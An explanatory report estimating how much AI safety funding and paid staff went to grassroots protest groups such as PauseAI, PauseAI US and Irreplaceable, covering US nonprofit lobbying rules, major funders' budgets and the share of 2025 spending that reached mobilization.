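# How much AI safety money and staff went to grassroots mobilization, and whether that explains small protests

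## What grassroots mobilization means, and who funds AI safety work

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing disasters, including human extinction. Most people in the field do research or advise governments, and philanthropists fund a large part of the work. Since 2023, when campaigners founded PauseAI to call for a halt to developing the most capable systems, a few groups have also tried to involve the public through street protests, local chapters and letters to legislators. Their protests have been small. Britain's biggest AI protest to that point, a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind in late February 2026, drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. One of the organizing groups put the day's total at 500. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

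One possible reason AI safety protests have been small is that almost nobody funded larger ones. Testing this requires defining grassroots mobilization, identifying who held the money, and establishing how they could legally spend it.

### Mobilization and the work around it

Grassroots mobilization is paid or volunteer work to get ordinary people to act together in public, through protests, local chapters, and mass contact with legislators. *AI safety advocacy*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes the typical job as that of an organising director, who recruits and manages volunteers, runs protests and call-in campaigns, and builds the email lists and chapters behind them. PauseAI is the clearest example of a group built around this work. Ben and Severin, two activists who surveyed AI outreach groups in 2025, judged it the best equipped to absorb new members, but they were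 hardly neutral, since they ran letter-writing sessions on its chat server.

Organizing, the slower part of mobilization, means recruiting, training and keeping volunteers who then recruit others. The political scientist Hahrie Han studied it in a 2014 book on civic associations, which Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists* summarizes. Han uses "mobilizing" more narrowly, for activating people who are already motivated, with success measured in signatures or emails sent. She says organizers coach volunteers, give them a say in how to pursue the group's goals and build relationships among them, so that they become able to lead. The chapters with the most engaged members both organized and mobilized. The difference matters a lot for budgets because an email petition is cheap, while training a volunteer takes months of somebody's salary.

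Mobilization competes with several related kinds of work for the same donors. Public communications are meant to change what people think, whether or not they then act. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, buys advertising for this purpose. In insider lobbying, professionals persuade lawmakers and officials directly, without a mass membership, as the AI Policy Network does with Congress and the executive branch. Policy researchers, such as those at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, write the analysis and proposals that lobbyists use. Technical researchers, such as those at the nonprofit FAR AI, try to make AI systems safer.

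Electoral spending supports or opposes candidates. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that Leading the Future, a network of political committees on the other side of the debate, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to back candidates friendly to the AI industry. The article also cited a 2025 report by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements. That report concluded that most AI safety advocacy had been "insider-focused" and cut off from wider public energy.

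### Hard cases and three definitions

Organizations mix these activities. A workable test is whether the group's own staff or members of the public are ultimately supposed to act.

ControlAI has done both insider lobbying and mobilization. It began as a think tank, then lobbied British MPs and Lords by writing to them without an introduction. By the time Ben and Severin wrote, its staff had spoken with 70 of them, and 31 had agreed to publicly oppose the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It also offered letter templates for people to send to their own representatives, which counts as mobilization because it encourages mass contact with legislators. It was still building the capacity to take in large numbers of volunteers, so it did little organizing in Han's sense.

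Encode is close to the reverse. Ben and Severin described it as an organization of high school and college students with local chapters that anyone could join or start, which is the structure of a grassroots movement. But its best-known results came through professional channels. It co-sponsored SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, helped pass the successor law SB 53 in 2025, and filed a court brief about OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

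Paid advertising is harder still, mainly because so much money is involved. In February 2026 FLI launched "Protect What's Human", an $8 million campaign. *Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) describes 60-second spots on children, creativity and manual work, one of which closed with a call to "regulate AI". According to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, the ads targeted voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Such ads can make a later protest easier to fill, but they don't recruit anyone to a chapter or give them a date and place to turn up.

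Because reasonable people will draw the line differently, estimates of mobilization's share need three definitions.

| Definition | What it counts | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Mobilizing groups, whose main activity is grassroots mobilization | PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI, Pull the Plug |
| Middle | Mobilizing groups and public-pressure groups, which ask the public to press decision makers but do much else besides | ControlAI, Encode |
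| Wide | All of the above and mass communications and advertising | FLI's advertising |

PauseAI US is a separate organization from PauseAI. Stop AI practises civil disobedience. Pull the Plug is a British campaign founded in late 2025 by a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

Each definition miscounts some work. The middle one counts whole organizations, so the hours ControlAI's staff spend meeting with MPs count as mobilization. The narrow one can miss protest work housed inside a larger organization. Irreplaceable, which launched on August 28, 2026, is hiring organizers for walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October, so its activities fit the narrow definition. But Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile article in a cryptocurrency news outlet, noted that the group named no donors and that one of its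 strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. If the Center funds part of the group, that spending may never appear under a protest group's name.

### Which money can pay for what

Under American tax law, a nonprofit's type determines how much of its donors' money it can spend on politics. A 501(c)(3) organization is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It may do some lobbying, but IRS (2021) guidance warned that too much puts its tax exemption at risk. Because "too much" is vague, Congress created an alternative in 1976. Tax Notes explained that many charities can instead choose fixed dollar limits, one for all lobbying and a lower one for "grass roots" lobbying. The Code of Federal Regulations caps the total at $1 million a year for a charity of any size, and section 4911 of the tax code sets the grass roots limit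 at a quarter of the total limit, so at most $250,000.

Those figures restrict a protest group less than they seem to, because the law defines grass roots lobbying narrowly. Under the regulation published in the eCFR, the US government's online compilation of federal rules, a message to the public counts only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and encourages the recipient to act. Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2021) gives charities the same three-part test. A march that demands slower AI development but mentions no bill doesn't meet the test, and neither do FLI's advertisements, going by Combs's description. An email asking thousands of supporters to call their senators about a named bill does. A charity can therefore use tax-deductible donations to pay organizers, train volunteers and hold rallies, and the limit starts to apply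 when it urges its members to act on a particular vote.

A 501(c)(4) organization may lobby without limit, but its donors get no tax deduction. Many groups run both a charity and a 501(c)(4). The Center for AI Safety, for example, has a separate Action Fund for advocacy. A political action committee (PAC) exists to influence elections, and a super PAC can raise unlimited sums as long as it spends them independently of candidates. Charities may not support or oppose candidates, and private foundations can't contribute to political campaigns. Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* lists the restriction on foundations among the reasons some work was beyond the reach of the field's biggest donor. Under these rules, a foundation can fund research or a rally far more easily than a campaign to pass a bill.

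### The main funders

That biggest donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, chooses most of Good Ventures' grants. Todd, who helped allocate a rival fund's 2024 round, estimated at the time that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. With funding this concentrated, one team's opinion of a category of work largely determines that category's share of the money.

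The sums have since grown. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that the organization had directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, and that its giving to technical AI safety had risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million. In March 2026 he cautioned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Two months later *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by a member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff, forecast around $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone for 2026.

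The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. For each applicant, evaluators called recommenders estimate how much good additional dollars would do, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that the 2025 round had twelve recommenders and ended with $34.3 million in recommended grants, more than the expected $10–20 million. For 2026, SFF expected to give out $20–40 million, including rounds for climate change and animal welfare.

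The Future of Life Institute (FLI) both funds other groups and runs its own programs. It is funded largely by a gift that Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, made in 2021. According to its *Finances* page, FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach. In 2024, according to unaudited figures on an earlier version of the page, it spent about $17 million, of which 11 percent, or roughly $1.9 million, went to media and outreach. This threefold rise in one organization's media and outreach spending is enough to noticeably raise the total under the wide definition of grassroots mobilization, but it doesn't change the total under the narrow one.

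The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to early-stage projects, in recent years mostly on AI risk. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin (2026) counted more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, about what SFF recommended in its 2025 round. The fund announced its closure in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head gave several reasons. One was that unusual grants, including those close to policy and non-partisan advocacy, had taken disproportionate time and created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. Most of the remaining balance is going through Lightcone Commons, a new pooled process that can pay 501(c)(4) groups as well as charities.

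Manifund is an online grant platform where people called "regranters" each receive a budget to give out on their own judgement. Their grants are usually small and often go to individuals, so Manifund is a plausible first place for an activist with no organization to seek funding.

These funders overlap. Tallinn pays for SFF and sits on FLI's board, and both he and Moskovitz take part in Lightcone Commons. FLI's grants also appear as income in its grantees' accounts, so adding all the budgets together would count some dollars twice.

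### Two explanations for small protests

The supply-side explanation is that AI protests are small because little was spent on organizing them. If it is right, more money for organizers should produce bigger crowds even if public opinion doesn't change. Felix De Simone, an organizing director at PauseAI US, took this view when he told Transformer that a pause was already "broadly popular" and that his group's job was to channel that popularity into action.

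The demand-side explanation is that AI safety protests are small because few people care enough about AI risk to turn out, however good the organizing is. If so, extra organizers would mostly find people who agree with them in a survey but stay at home, and crowds would grow only if people became more concerned.

Both can be partly true. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people in a city would march against AI companies if someone asked them properly, and that organizers have the staff to bring out 3 percent of them, a crowd of 300. Doubling either the number of willing people or the share organizers can bring out would double the crowd, so you can't tell from a small crowd alone which of the two is low. They also affect each other. Organizing as Han describes it strengthens people's motivation as well as making use of it, and some donors may hold back because the crowds are small, in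 which case thin funding would be partly a result of low turnout.

### Why a small share does not prove underfunding

If mobilization receives one or two percent of AI safety money, that share alone doesn't show that it is underfunded. A kind of work is underfunded when the next dollar spent on it would do more good than the next dollar spent elsewhere, and the share shows only where past dollars went. Some work also costs less, because volunteers march for free, while research on large AI models needs expensive computing and staff whom AI companies would pay far more. Coefficient Giving has historically tried to make the next dollar do equal good across its programs, and a funder that did this perfectly could still give them very unequal shares.

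Good groups can also be held back by things other than a shortage of money. When a commenter on the recruiting post asked why several respected AI safety organizations still had room for more funding, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that some were trying to diversify their donors, some were waiting in a queue that staff had no time to clear, and some could use more money productively but not well enough to meet the funder's bar. Only the last reason is a judgement on the work. Lundin thinks the field's main shortage will soon be organizations able to absorb money, rather than money itself.

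People in the field say that mobilization is short of funds. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, called grassroots groups "very underfunded" relative to the rest of AI safety, in both 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) money. Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, and knows the sector from inside, but the post is also an appeal for donations. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI safety leaders picked advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. However, 80,000 Hours includes insider lobbying and coalition-building in its definition of advocacy, so the leaders may have wanted more lobbying rather than more protests.

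A funder's failure to find good grantees does not prove that it has spent the right amount. Berger wrote that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants went to organizations that did not exist until its staff recruited a founder or in effect incubated them. An area with no organizations to fund yet can therefore look the same as one that does not deserve money.

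## Income and paid staff of the groups that organize protests

Grassroots organizations were asking for money, and the two with known budgets were very small. PauseAI's international body ran on less than $600,000 in total from 2023 to mid-2026, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal published around June 2026 by PauseAI chief executive Maxime Fournes and Matilda da Rui. PauseAI US took in $288,000 in 2024. The budgets of Stop AI, Pull the Plug and Irreplaceable are unknown.

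Nearly all of these figures come from fundraising appeals. The people who wrote them knew the accounts but had a reason to stress how little they had to spend, and the main outside check is a single American tax return. At least one claim in the June 2026 appeal is disputed. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people at an assembly after the February march in London came round to demanding a pause "of their own accord". Someone who had been there replied that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organizing groups had settled on the demand before the march began. The dispute isn't about the accounts, but it is a reason to read the rest of the appeal as advocacy.

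### PauseAI Global

The international body, usually called PauseAI Global, is a Dutch foundation established in February 2024. According to its *Legal Information*, its tax status lets donors deduct their gifts, though this is of little use to Americans.

PauseAI Global had almost no paid staff for its first two years or so. Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, told a prospective donor in late 2024 that Global had no full-time employees and that Joep Meindertsma ran most of it while also running a company. She was arguing that the donor should give to her own group instead, but PauseAI itself wrote in an undated roadmap, probably from before 2026, that almost everyone working on it was a volunteer.

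When it wrote the roadmap, PauseAI had about €90,000 in the bank and had funded more than €40,000 in "microgrants" for volunteer projects. It also had a Google advertising grant of $10,000 a month, which would be $120,000 over a full year. The grant could bring in sign-ups but couldn't be used to pay organizers, and PauseAI may not have counted it in the $600,000.

PauseAI's roadmap listed the staff it would add at different levels of funding. With no new funding, it planned to hire an organizing director to manage volunteers and events. An extra €200,000 would pay for a social media director, a video creator and a web designer. At €600,000, it would hire a campaign director to help organize large campaigns and protests, plus directors for press and policy. PauseAI Global spent less than €600,000 in its first three years combined, so under this plan it never had the money for someone whose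 main job was large protests. That supports the supply-side explanation, but the group's priorities also mattered, since the plan put video and web design ahead of the campaign director.

After new leadership took over in December 2025, PauseAI Global hired an executive team and several country organizers, choosing people with experience of building movements. Da Rui and Fournes gave no headcount, but they estimated that keeping the executive team and holding two volunteer conferences would cost at least $300,000 a year. PauseAI US had budgeted $260,000 for three full-time salaries in late 2024, so $300,000 probably covers a handful of people at most. In June 2026, PauseAI Global had enough money to last until October.

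The appeal also sought money to expand. About $1 million a year would pay for five new hires, two of them regional organizers and the other three working on operations, policy and fundraising. About $3.5 million would raise the number of regional organizers to five, add lobbyists in places such as Britain and the EU, and pay for the group's first advertising campaigns. Funding for chapters would grow roughly tenfold between those two levels. Even at the higher level, much of the new money would go to communications and professional advocacy.

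Da Rui and Fournes didn't name their main donors, but they wrote that a fundraising director would ensure PauseAI was "never again one grant away from closing", which suggests it had depended on a few large gifts.

Volunteers do much of PauseAI's work. Fournes worked full time for PauseAI for two years without pay, mostly building the French chapter. A software developer who commented on the appeal had quit a job and had volunteered full time since March 2026. Others got small stipends. In December 2025 PauseAI set out to raise €21,000 to give at least ten volunteers €175 a month each through 2026, which it thought was enough to let someone with a few free hours at weekends lead a chapter. Comparing PauseAI's budget with a think tank's therefore understates PauseAI's hours of work, although few people can work unpaid for long.

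### PauseAI US

PauseAI US's finances are better documented. In late 2024 it announced on Manifund that its funding had fallen short and would run out at the end of the year. It then had three full-time employees: Elmore, operations director Lee Green, and organizing director Felix De Simone. It put salaries at $260,000 a year, operating costs at about $24,000, and events at $7,500 to $15,000. The yearly budget was therefore just under $300,000, nearly nine-tenths of it for salaries.

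For the first half of 2025 the group wanted $150,000, in return for which it promised a protest every quarter, monthly leafleting, a monthly social event and at least two public lobbying events, alongside its newsletter and chat server. The events themselves cost very little, so donations mostly paid for the time of people who could recruit marchers and look after volunteers. The group had less of that time than one might expect from a staff of three. Green ran operations, and Elmore was still hoping to free herself from administration. De Simone worked in Washington, where he lobbied Congress directly and helped constituents contact their representatives.

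The appeal raised $100,000, two-thirds of its target. PauseAI US's ledger on Manifund lists twelve gifts, one for $90,000, so the other eleven totaled $10,000. The large gift was probably from Greg Colbourn, an individual donor, who wrote on the appeal that he had given one bitcoin. A bitcoin was then worth around $90,000.

Lucidodata's *PAUSEAI US*, a summary of the group's 2024 tax return, gives income of $288,000 and spending of $249,000. That income probably already includes the $100,000 from Manifund, because Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, which draws on grantmakers' tax returns, records that money as a 2024 grant. If so, one person supplied almost a third of the group's income that year, and without the appeal PauseAI US would have spent about $61,000 more than it received.

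Lucidodata's summary also lists five officers and board members, all unpaid, which is hard to reconcile with an appeal that counted Elmore among the full-time staff. She may have been paid through the charity that sponsored the group before it had its own tax-exempt status, or the form may have covered only part of the year's arrangements. Either way, the group probably had some paid staff, because a group run by volunteers that spent so little on events would be unlikely to spend $249,000.

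Raising the money took weeks of the director's time, which is a lot for an organization of three people. That same winter, PauseAI US competed in a donation election, in which users of the Effective Altruism Forum voted on how to divide a pot of money. It ranked well but won nothing. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore later wrote that she had spent "tons of time" answering demanding questions, and that some donors gave separately because they had read her answers. She thought the effort was worth it financially but declined to repeat it.

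The largest gift on record since then came from the Future of Life Institute. Its grant notice, *PauseAI US*, published on May 12, 2026, lists $200,000 to raise public awareness and "build community engagement". The notice doesn't give the year of the grant, so the money could be from 2025 or 2026. It would cover about two-thirds of a year at late-2024 costs.

In mid-2026 Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, wrote that the group had three employees: himself, Elmore and De Simone. It had also had three in late 2024, but a fundraiser had since replaced the operations director. Between those dates, the group won its own charitable status, which let it stop paying Manifund a 5 percent fee. It later stopped working with Manifund in protest at someone the platform had hired. Volunteers run the local groups. PauseAI US advertised the position as 5 to 10 hours a week, so four to eight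 local leaders together give about as much time as one full-time organizer.

### Two PauseAIs, and then a federation

PauseAI Global and PauseAI US were already separate legal entities in late 2024, before the upheavals of 2026. Elmore said this was because her group lobbied and so had to follow American law closely. Elmore and Meindertsma also disagreed about how to spend money. Meindertsma wanted to pay stipends to volunteers, which is easy in the Netherlands, while Elmore wanted employees who would coordinate volunteers for a fixed program of protests and grassroots lobbying.

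The separation complicated fundraising. Michael Dickens, a donor, told PauseAI US in 2024 that he would rather give to one organization that could spend the money wherever it was most useful. Elmore advised him to choose hers, because it was better run and the leading AI companies were American. In 2026 another prospective donor considered PauseAI US partly for tax reasons, since most of the donor's charitable money was in an account that made it simpler to give to an American charity.

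The shared name also meant that each group could lose donations over the other's behavior. One commenter on PauseAI Global's appeal objected to Elmore's personal attacks on people in AI safety, including himself. He refused to give to PauseAI US while she was there, or to Global while it kept the same name and said so little about the groups' common history. Other readers liked Elmore's bluntness, and one was considering a donation partly because of it. Nobody has estimated how much the groups gained or lost in donations as a result.

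In 2026, PauseAI Global separated from its own national chapters. PauseAI Global (2026) set out the new federated structure in a charter dated March 26. Chapters agree to common values and messages, and use the name under a license that Global can revoke. They are also supposed to be separate legal entities that raise their own money, so some lost their only source of income.

The British chapter had the most to lose. Its director, Joseph Miller, wrote in *One Year of PauseAI UK* that all its staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year. PauseAI Global had paid all of this so far but could continue only until the end of June 2026. In an undated appeal from 2026, PauseAI UK reported that it had enough money for about three months at minimal spending and had received around £13,000 in donations over the previous two months. That is £6,500 a month against normal costs of roughly £8,300, so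 the chapter was closer to breaking even than the appeal suggests, though donations that arrive during an emergency may not continue.

This chapter co-organized the London march of about 300 people. Its two named staff are Miller, who is also doing a doctorate at Oxford, and his deputy, da Rui. At $1.30 to the pound, its budget was about $130,000 a year, about two-thirds of what PauseAI Global spent in an average year across all its countries. The budget also covered other work, including an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind that more than 60 British politicians signed.

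PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff, and da Rui and Fournes called it their first self-sustaining chapter. It had started ten new local groups since December. In Germany, another full-time organizer joined after a volunteer conference in February, although the appeal doesn't make clear who pays for the post. The Australian chapter's director described himself as a volunteer and a maths teacher with no political connections.

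### Stop AI, Pull the Plug and Irreplaceable

Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that two people who had been involved in PauseAI founded Stop AI in 2024, after a dispute over their push for illegal civil disobedience. Elmore told the magazine that she had "kicked them out". Stop AI's income, donors and payroll are unknown. Its budget may well be small, since civil disobedience needs few people and little equipment, but that is a guess.

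Pull the Plug's finances and staffing are just as unclear. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that the group put up posters at OpenAI's London office to protest the company's role in AI-powered warfare. It also reports the launch of a new AI safety movement called Humans First, but gives no funding or staff figures for either group.

Irreplaceable may turn out to be the largest of these groups. Protos reported that it was paying organizers $2,000 a week. According to the job description, each organizer covers about a dozen "flagship" campuses through high-volume outreach, political partnerships and a program for online creators. Protos also reported that the founder of an AI safety fellowship had said Irreplaceable originated from the Center for AI Safety. If that is right, the Center or its donors may have paid for the launch. The group's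 privacy page names an Education Fund and an Action Fund, which appear to be the usual pairing of a charity and a 501(c)(4).

Irreplaceable's home page calls the group a "people-powered movement" and takes donations through ActBlue, a payment service for progressive causes, but it lists no donors, staff or pay rates. The figure of $2,000 a week therefore rests on one unfriendly report of a job advertisement. That wage is plausible for a short campaign. It is equivalent to $104,000 over a full year, compared with an average of about $87,000 at PauseAI US in late 2024.

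Irreplaceable wants walkouts at more than 100 colleges on October 20. If each organizer covered a dozen campuses, that would take about nine organizers. Paying each of them $2,000 a week from the launch on August 28 until the walkout would cost roughly $135,000. Some colleges may organize themselves, and other groups will do part of the work. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Humans in Control, which Gates founded. Most of the partners come from outside AI safety and have members and staff that no AI safety donor paid for.

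### Totals by year

The yearly totals combine different kinds of figures. PauseAI Global's income is public only as a three-year sum, so the table uses the average, just under $200,000, for each year up to 2025. The real amounts were probably lower at the start and higher later, since the hiring came at the end. The PauseAI US figures come from a tax return for 2024 and a plan for 2025. The 2026 column shows the groups' stated yearly running costs, not income, and assumes that PauseAI US's costs are the same as in late 2024. PauseAI UK is listed separately only in 2026 because Global's figures already include its earlier costs.

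| Group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (yearly rate) | Paid staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | under $200,000 | under $200,000 | under $200,000 | $300,000 minimum | Executive team and several country organizers; number unknown |
| PauseAI US | unknown | $249,000 spent, $288,000 received | about $295,000 planned | about $295,000 assumed | 3 in late 2024, 3 in mid-2026 |
| PauseAI UK | in Global's figure | in Global's figure | in Global's figure | about $130,000 | Director and deputy director named |
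| PauseAI France | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | Some; number unknown |
| Stop AI | not yet founded | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Pull the Plug | not yet founded | not yet founded | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Irreplaceable | not yet founded | not yet founded | not yet founded | unknown; perhaps $135,000 in organizers' pay by October 20 | unknown; perhaps 9 organizers |
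| **Total of known spending** | **under $200,000** | **under $450,000** | **under $500,000** | **about $725,000, without Irreplaceable** | |

The missing income figures are unlikely to change the total much through 2025. Stop AI would have needed several hundred thousand dollars a year to double it, and the French chapter began with Fournes working unpaid. The total for 2026 is much less certain. If Irreplaceable kept nine organizers for a full year at $2,000 a week, they would cost over $900,000, more than PauseAI Global, PauseAI US and PauseAI UK say they need combined.

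The total would also be much larger if it included the public-pressure groups. Fournes, replying to a reader who asked why other campaigns drew more support, put ControlAI's operating budget at roughly ten times PauseAI's. He was explaining away a weakness of his own group, but if he is roughly right, ControlAI alone would add several times as much money as all of PauseAI Global.

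## The share of AI safety grant money that reaches mobilization

The mobilizing groups with known budgets spent less than $500,000 combined in 2025. Their share of AI safety money depends on the field's total, and published totals differ widely. Stephen McAleese, who compiled a total to help people looking for grants, arrived at about $111 million for 2024. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field, published a map in October 2026 that came to $2.879 billion.

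### McAleese's tally

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese 2023, updated January 2025) uses the public grant databases of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and other funders. It counts only research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, especially existential risks, and excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation or jobs.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
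| Open Philanthropy | $46M | $63.6M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30M | $13.2M |
| US National Science Foundation | $10M | $10M |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | none | $9.9M |
| Future of Life Institute | not given | $5M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3M | $4M |
| AI Safety Fund, set up by AI companies | none | $3M |
| Manifund | not given | $1.5M |
| Other | not given | $1M |
| Total | not given | $111.2M |

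Year-to-year changes don't mean much, because funders often record a multi-year grant all at once. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, so McAleese removed those grants from Open Philanthropy's column to reduce double counting.

Nothing in the table is labeled as advocacy or protest. McAleese sorted the money by funder, and his definition covered research, so a grant to a protest group would either be included in a funder's total without being identified or be left out. He also left most individual donors out of his main chart, and PauseAI US depended heavily on one such donor in 2024.

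The total can depend heavily on whether one counts gifts when they arrive or when they are spent. McAleese excluded the cryptocurrency that FLI received in 2021, which was sensible, since FLI had spent only a small part of it. But the gift was then worth $665 million, about twice the $336 million that, by his count, Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety since 2017.

Published figures for Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving in 2024 vary widely. McAleese put it at $63.6 million. The chief executive's letter gave $46 million for technical AI safety alone. Coefficient Giving's (formerly Open Philanthropy's) *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) put 2024 commitments at $168 million for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people for the field). All three figures could be right for what they cover, but a protest group's share of the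 funder's money would be more than three times as large under the lowest figure as under the highest.

### Why Weiss-Blatt's total is so much larger

Fortune (2025) described Weiss-Blatt as a scholar of tech culture who had spent years mapping what she calls the "AI doom" ecosystem. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured rather than organic. By then she had counted over $1 billion from donors including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

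About 71 percent of her October 2026 total, or roughly $2.04 billion, is Coefficient Giving's money. McAleese had $63.6 million for the same funder in 2024. Coefficient's own figures close most of that gap:

1. Widen the definition from research to everything in Coefficient's AI portfolio, and the 2024 figure rises from $63.6 million to $168 million.
2. Add the other years. McAleese's $336 million appears to stop at the end of 2023. Adding $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025 brings the running total to $855 million.
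3. Add 2026, when Coefficient said it was on track to commit over $1 billion. The total is now about $1.86 billion, some of it money that Coefficient had promised but not yet paid, or expected to promise by December.

About $190 million remains unexplained. A broader definition for the years before 2024 or commitments that run past 2026 could account for it. This suggests that Weiss-Blatt's figure for Coefficient is large mainly because it covers a decade and includes money not yet paid out, but it doesn't show exactly how she calculated the figure.

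The other 29 percent, about $835 million, covers all other donors. Double counting is a bigger risk here because her map mixes grants with transfers between organizations. A map that includes both Buterin's gift to FLI and the grants FLI later made from it counts the same dollars twice. How much this inflates her total is unclear.

The Bull Moose Project reported a still larger number. According to the New York Post's account of its report, a network of donors around Coefficient had already spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, quoted that account and called it deceptive. The $5.9 billion very probably includes causes unrelated to AI. By McAleese's count, only about 12 percent of Open Philanthropy's first $2.8 billion went to AI safety.

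Neither of these larger totals is a suitable denominator for one year's protest spending. The mobilizing groups' 2025 budgets are less than 0.02 percent of the $2.879 billion total, but that total covers about ten years of giving.

### The total for 2025

The most recent full year is 2025, and its figures are better than those for earlier years. The total below counts money only when it leaves the first funder, so regrants are not counted twice.

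| Funder | 2025 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3M | Recommended grants |
| Future of Life Institute | $46.2M | All spending, including $26.7M in grants |
| Subtotal | $431.5M | |
| Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $110M | Rough estimates |
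| Total | about $540M | |

The table counts the Future of Life Institute's full spending because the institute did little fundraising in 2025 and says it covered the rest of its spending from its own funds. The table leaves out the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, which together distributed less than $10 million, some of it from donors already counted.

The fourth row is the least reliable. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed around $60 million in 2025, but part of that went to nuclear risk and other causes. Philanthropic spending was therefore between $430 million, counting only the first three rows, and $540 million. This is consistent with the estimate in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) that 30 to 60 people worldwide direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year in AI safety grants.

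Some of the money in the first three rows isn't for AI either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA. About $9.7 million of the fund's total was in matching pledges, which grantees would receive only if they raised money elsewhere. Coefficient's description of its $351 million doesn't mention AI policy, so the real total is higher if it kept policy grants in a separate budget. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page recruiting research fellows, put the technical team's grants at over $150 million, so up to about $200 million of the $351 million went to something other than technical research.

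AI companies also pay for safety research. McAleese estimated what it would cost to run their safety teams as nonprofits. He multiplied his guess of each team's size by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover benefits, offices and computing. He assumed that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a British startup, had 25 to 95 safety staff in total, which gave an estimate of $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

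That estimate is very old for this industry. It puts Anthropic at 164 employees, and McAleese thought it was probably too low because the companies spend so much on computing. If we assume that the teams and their costs had grown tenfold by 2025, the figure would be $320 million, and philanthropy and company spending together would total between about $460 million and $860 million.

Neither total includes government money, and including it would make mobilization's share even smaller. In 2023 Britain announced £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce, about $130 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is more than McAleese's total for 2024.

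### The share in 2025

Under the narrow definition, PauseAI Global and PauseAI US account for up to $500,000. Stop AI and Pull the Plug have no public financial accounts, so the upper end of the range is double that figure, or $1 million.

The middle definition adds ControlAI and Encode. Fournes put ControlAI's budget at ten times PauseAI's, which would be $2 million if he meant a typical year at PauseAI Global and $5 million if he meant both PauseAI organizations. For Encode, the minimum is the $516,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025, and the maximum of $1.5 million is a guess. The middle total is then $3 million to $7.5 million, most of which depends on Fournes's one remark.

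The wide definition adds the $5.8 million that FLI spent on media and outreach, for a total of $8.8 million to $13.3 million.

The low end of each share in the table is the lowest spending divided by the highest total, and the high end is the highest spending divided by the lowest total. Under the narrow definition, the share ranges from 0.09 percent ($0.5 million of $540 million) to 0.23 percent ($1 million of $430 million).

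| Definition | Spending in 2025 | Share of philanthropy | Share of philanthropy and company spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $0.5M–$1.0M | 0.09%–0.23% | 0.06%–0.22% |
| Middle | $3.0M–$7.5M | 0.6%–1.7% | 0.3%–1.6% |
| Wide | $8.8M–$13.3M | 1.6%–3.1% | 1.0%–2.9% |

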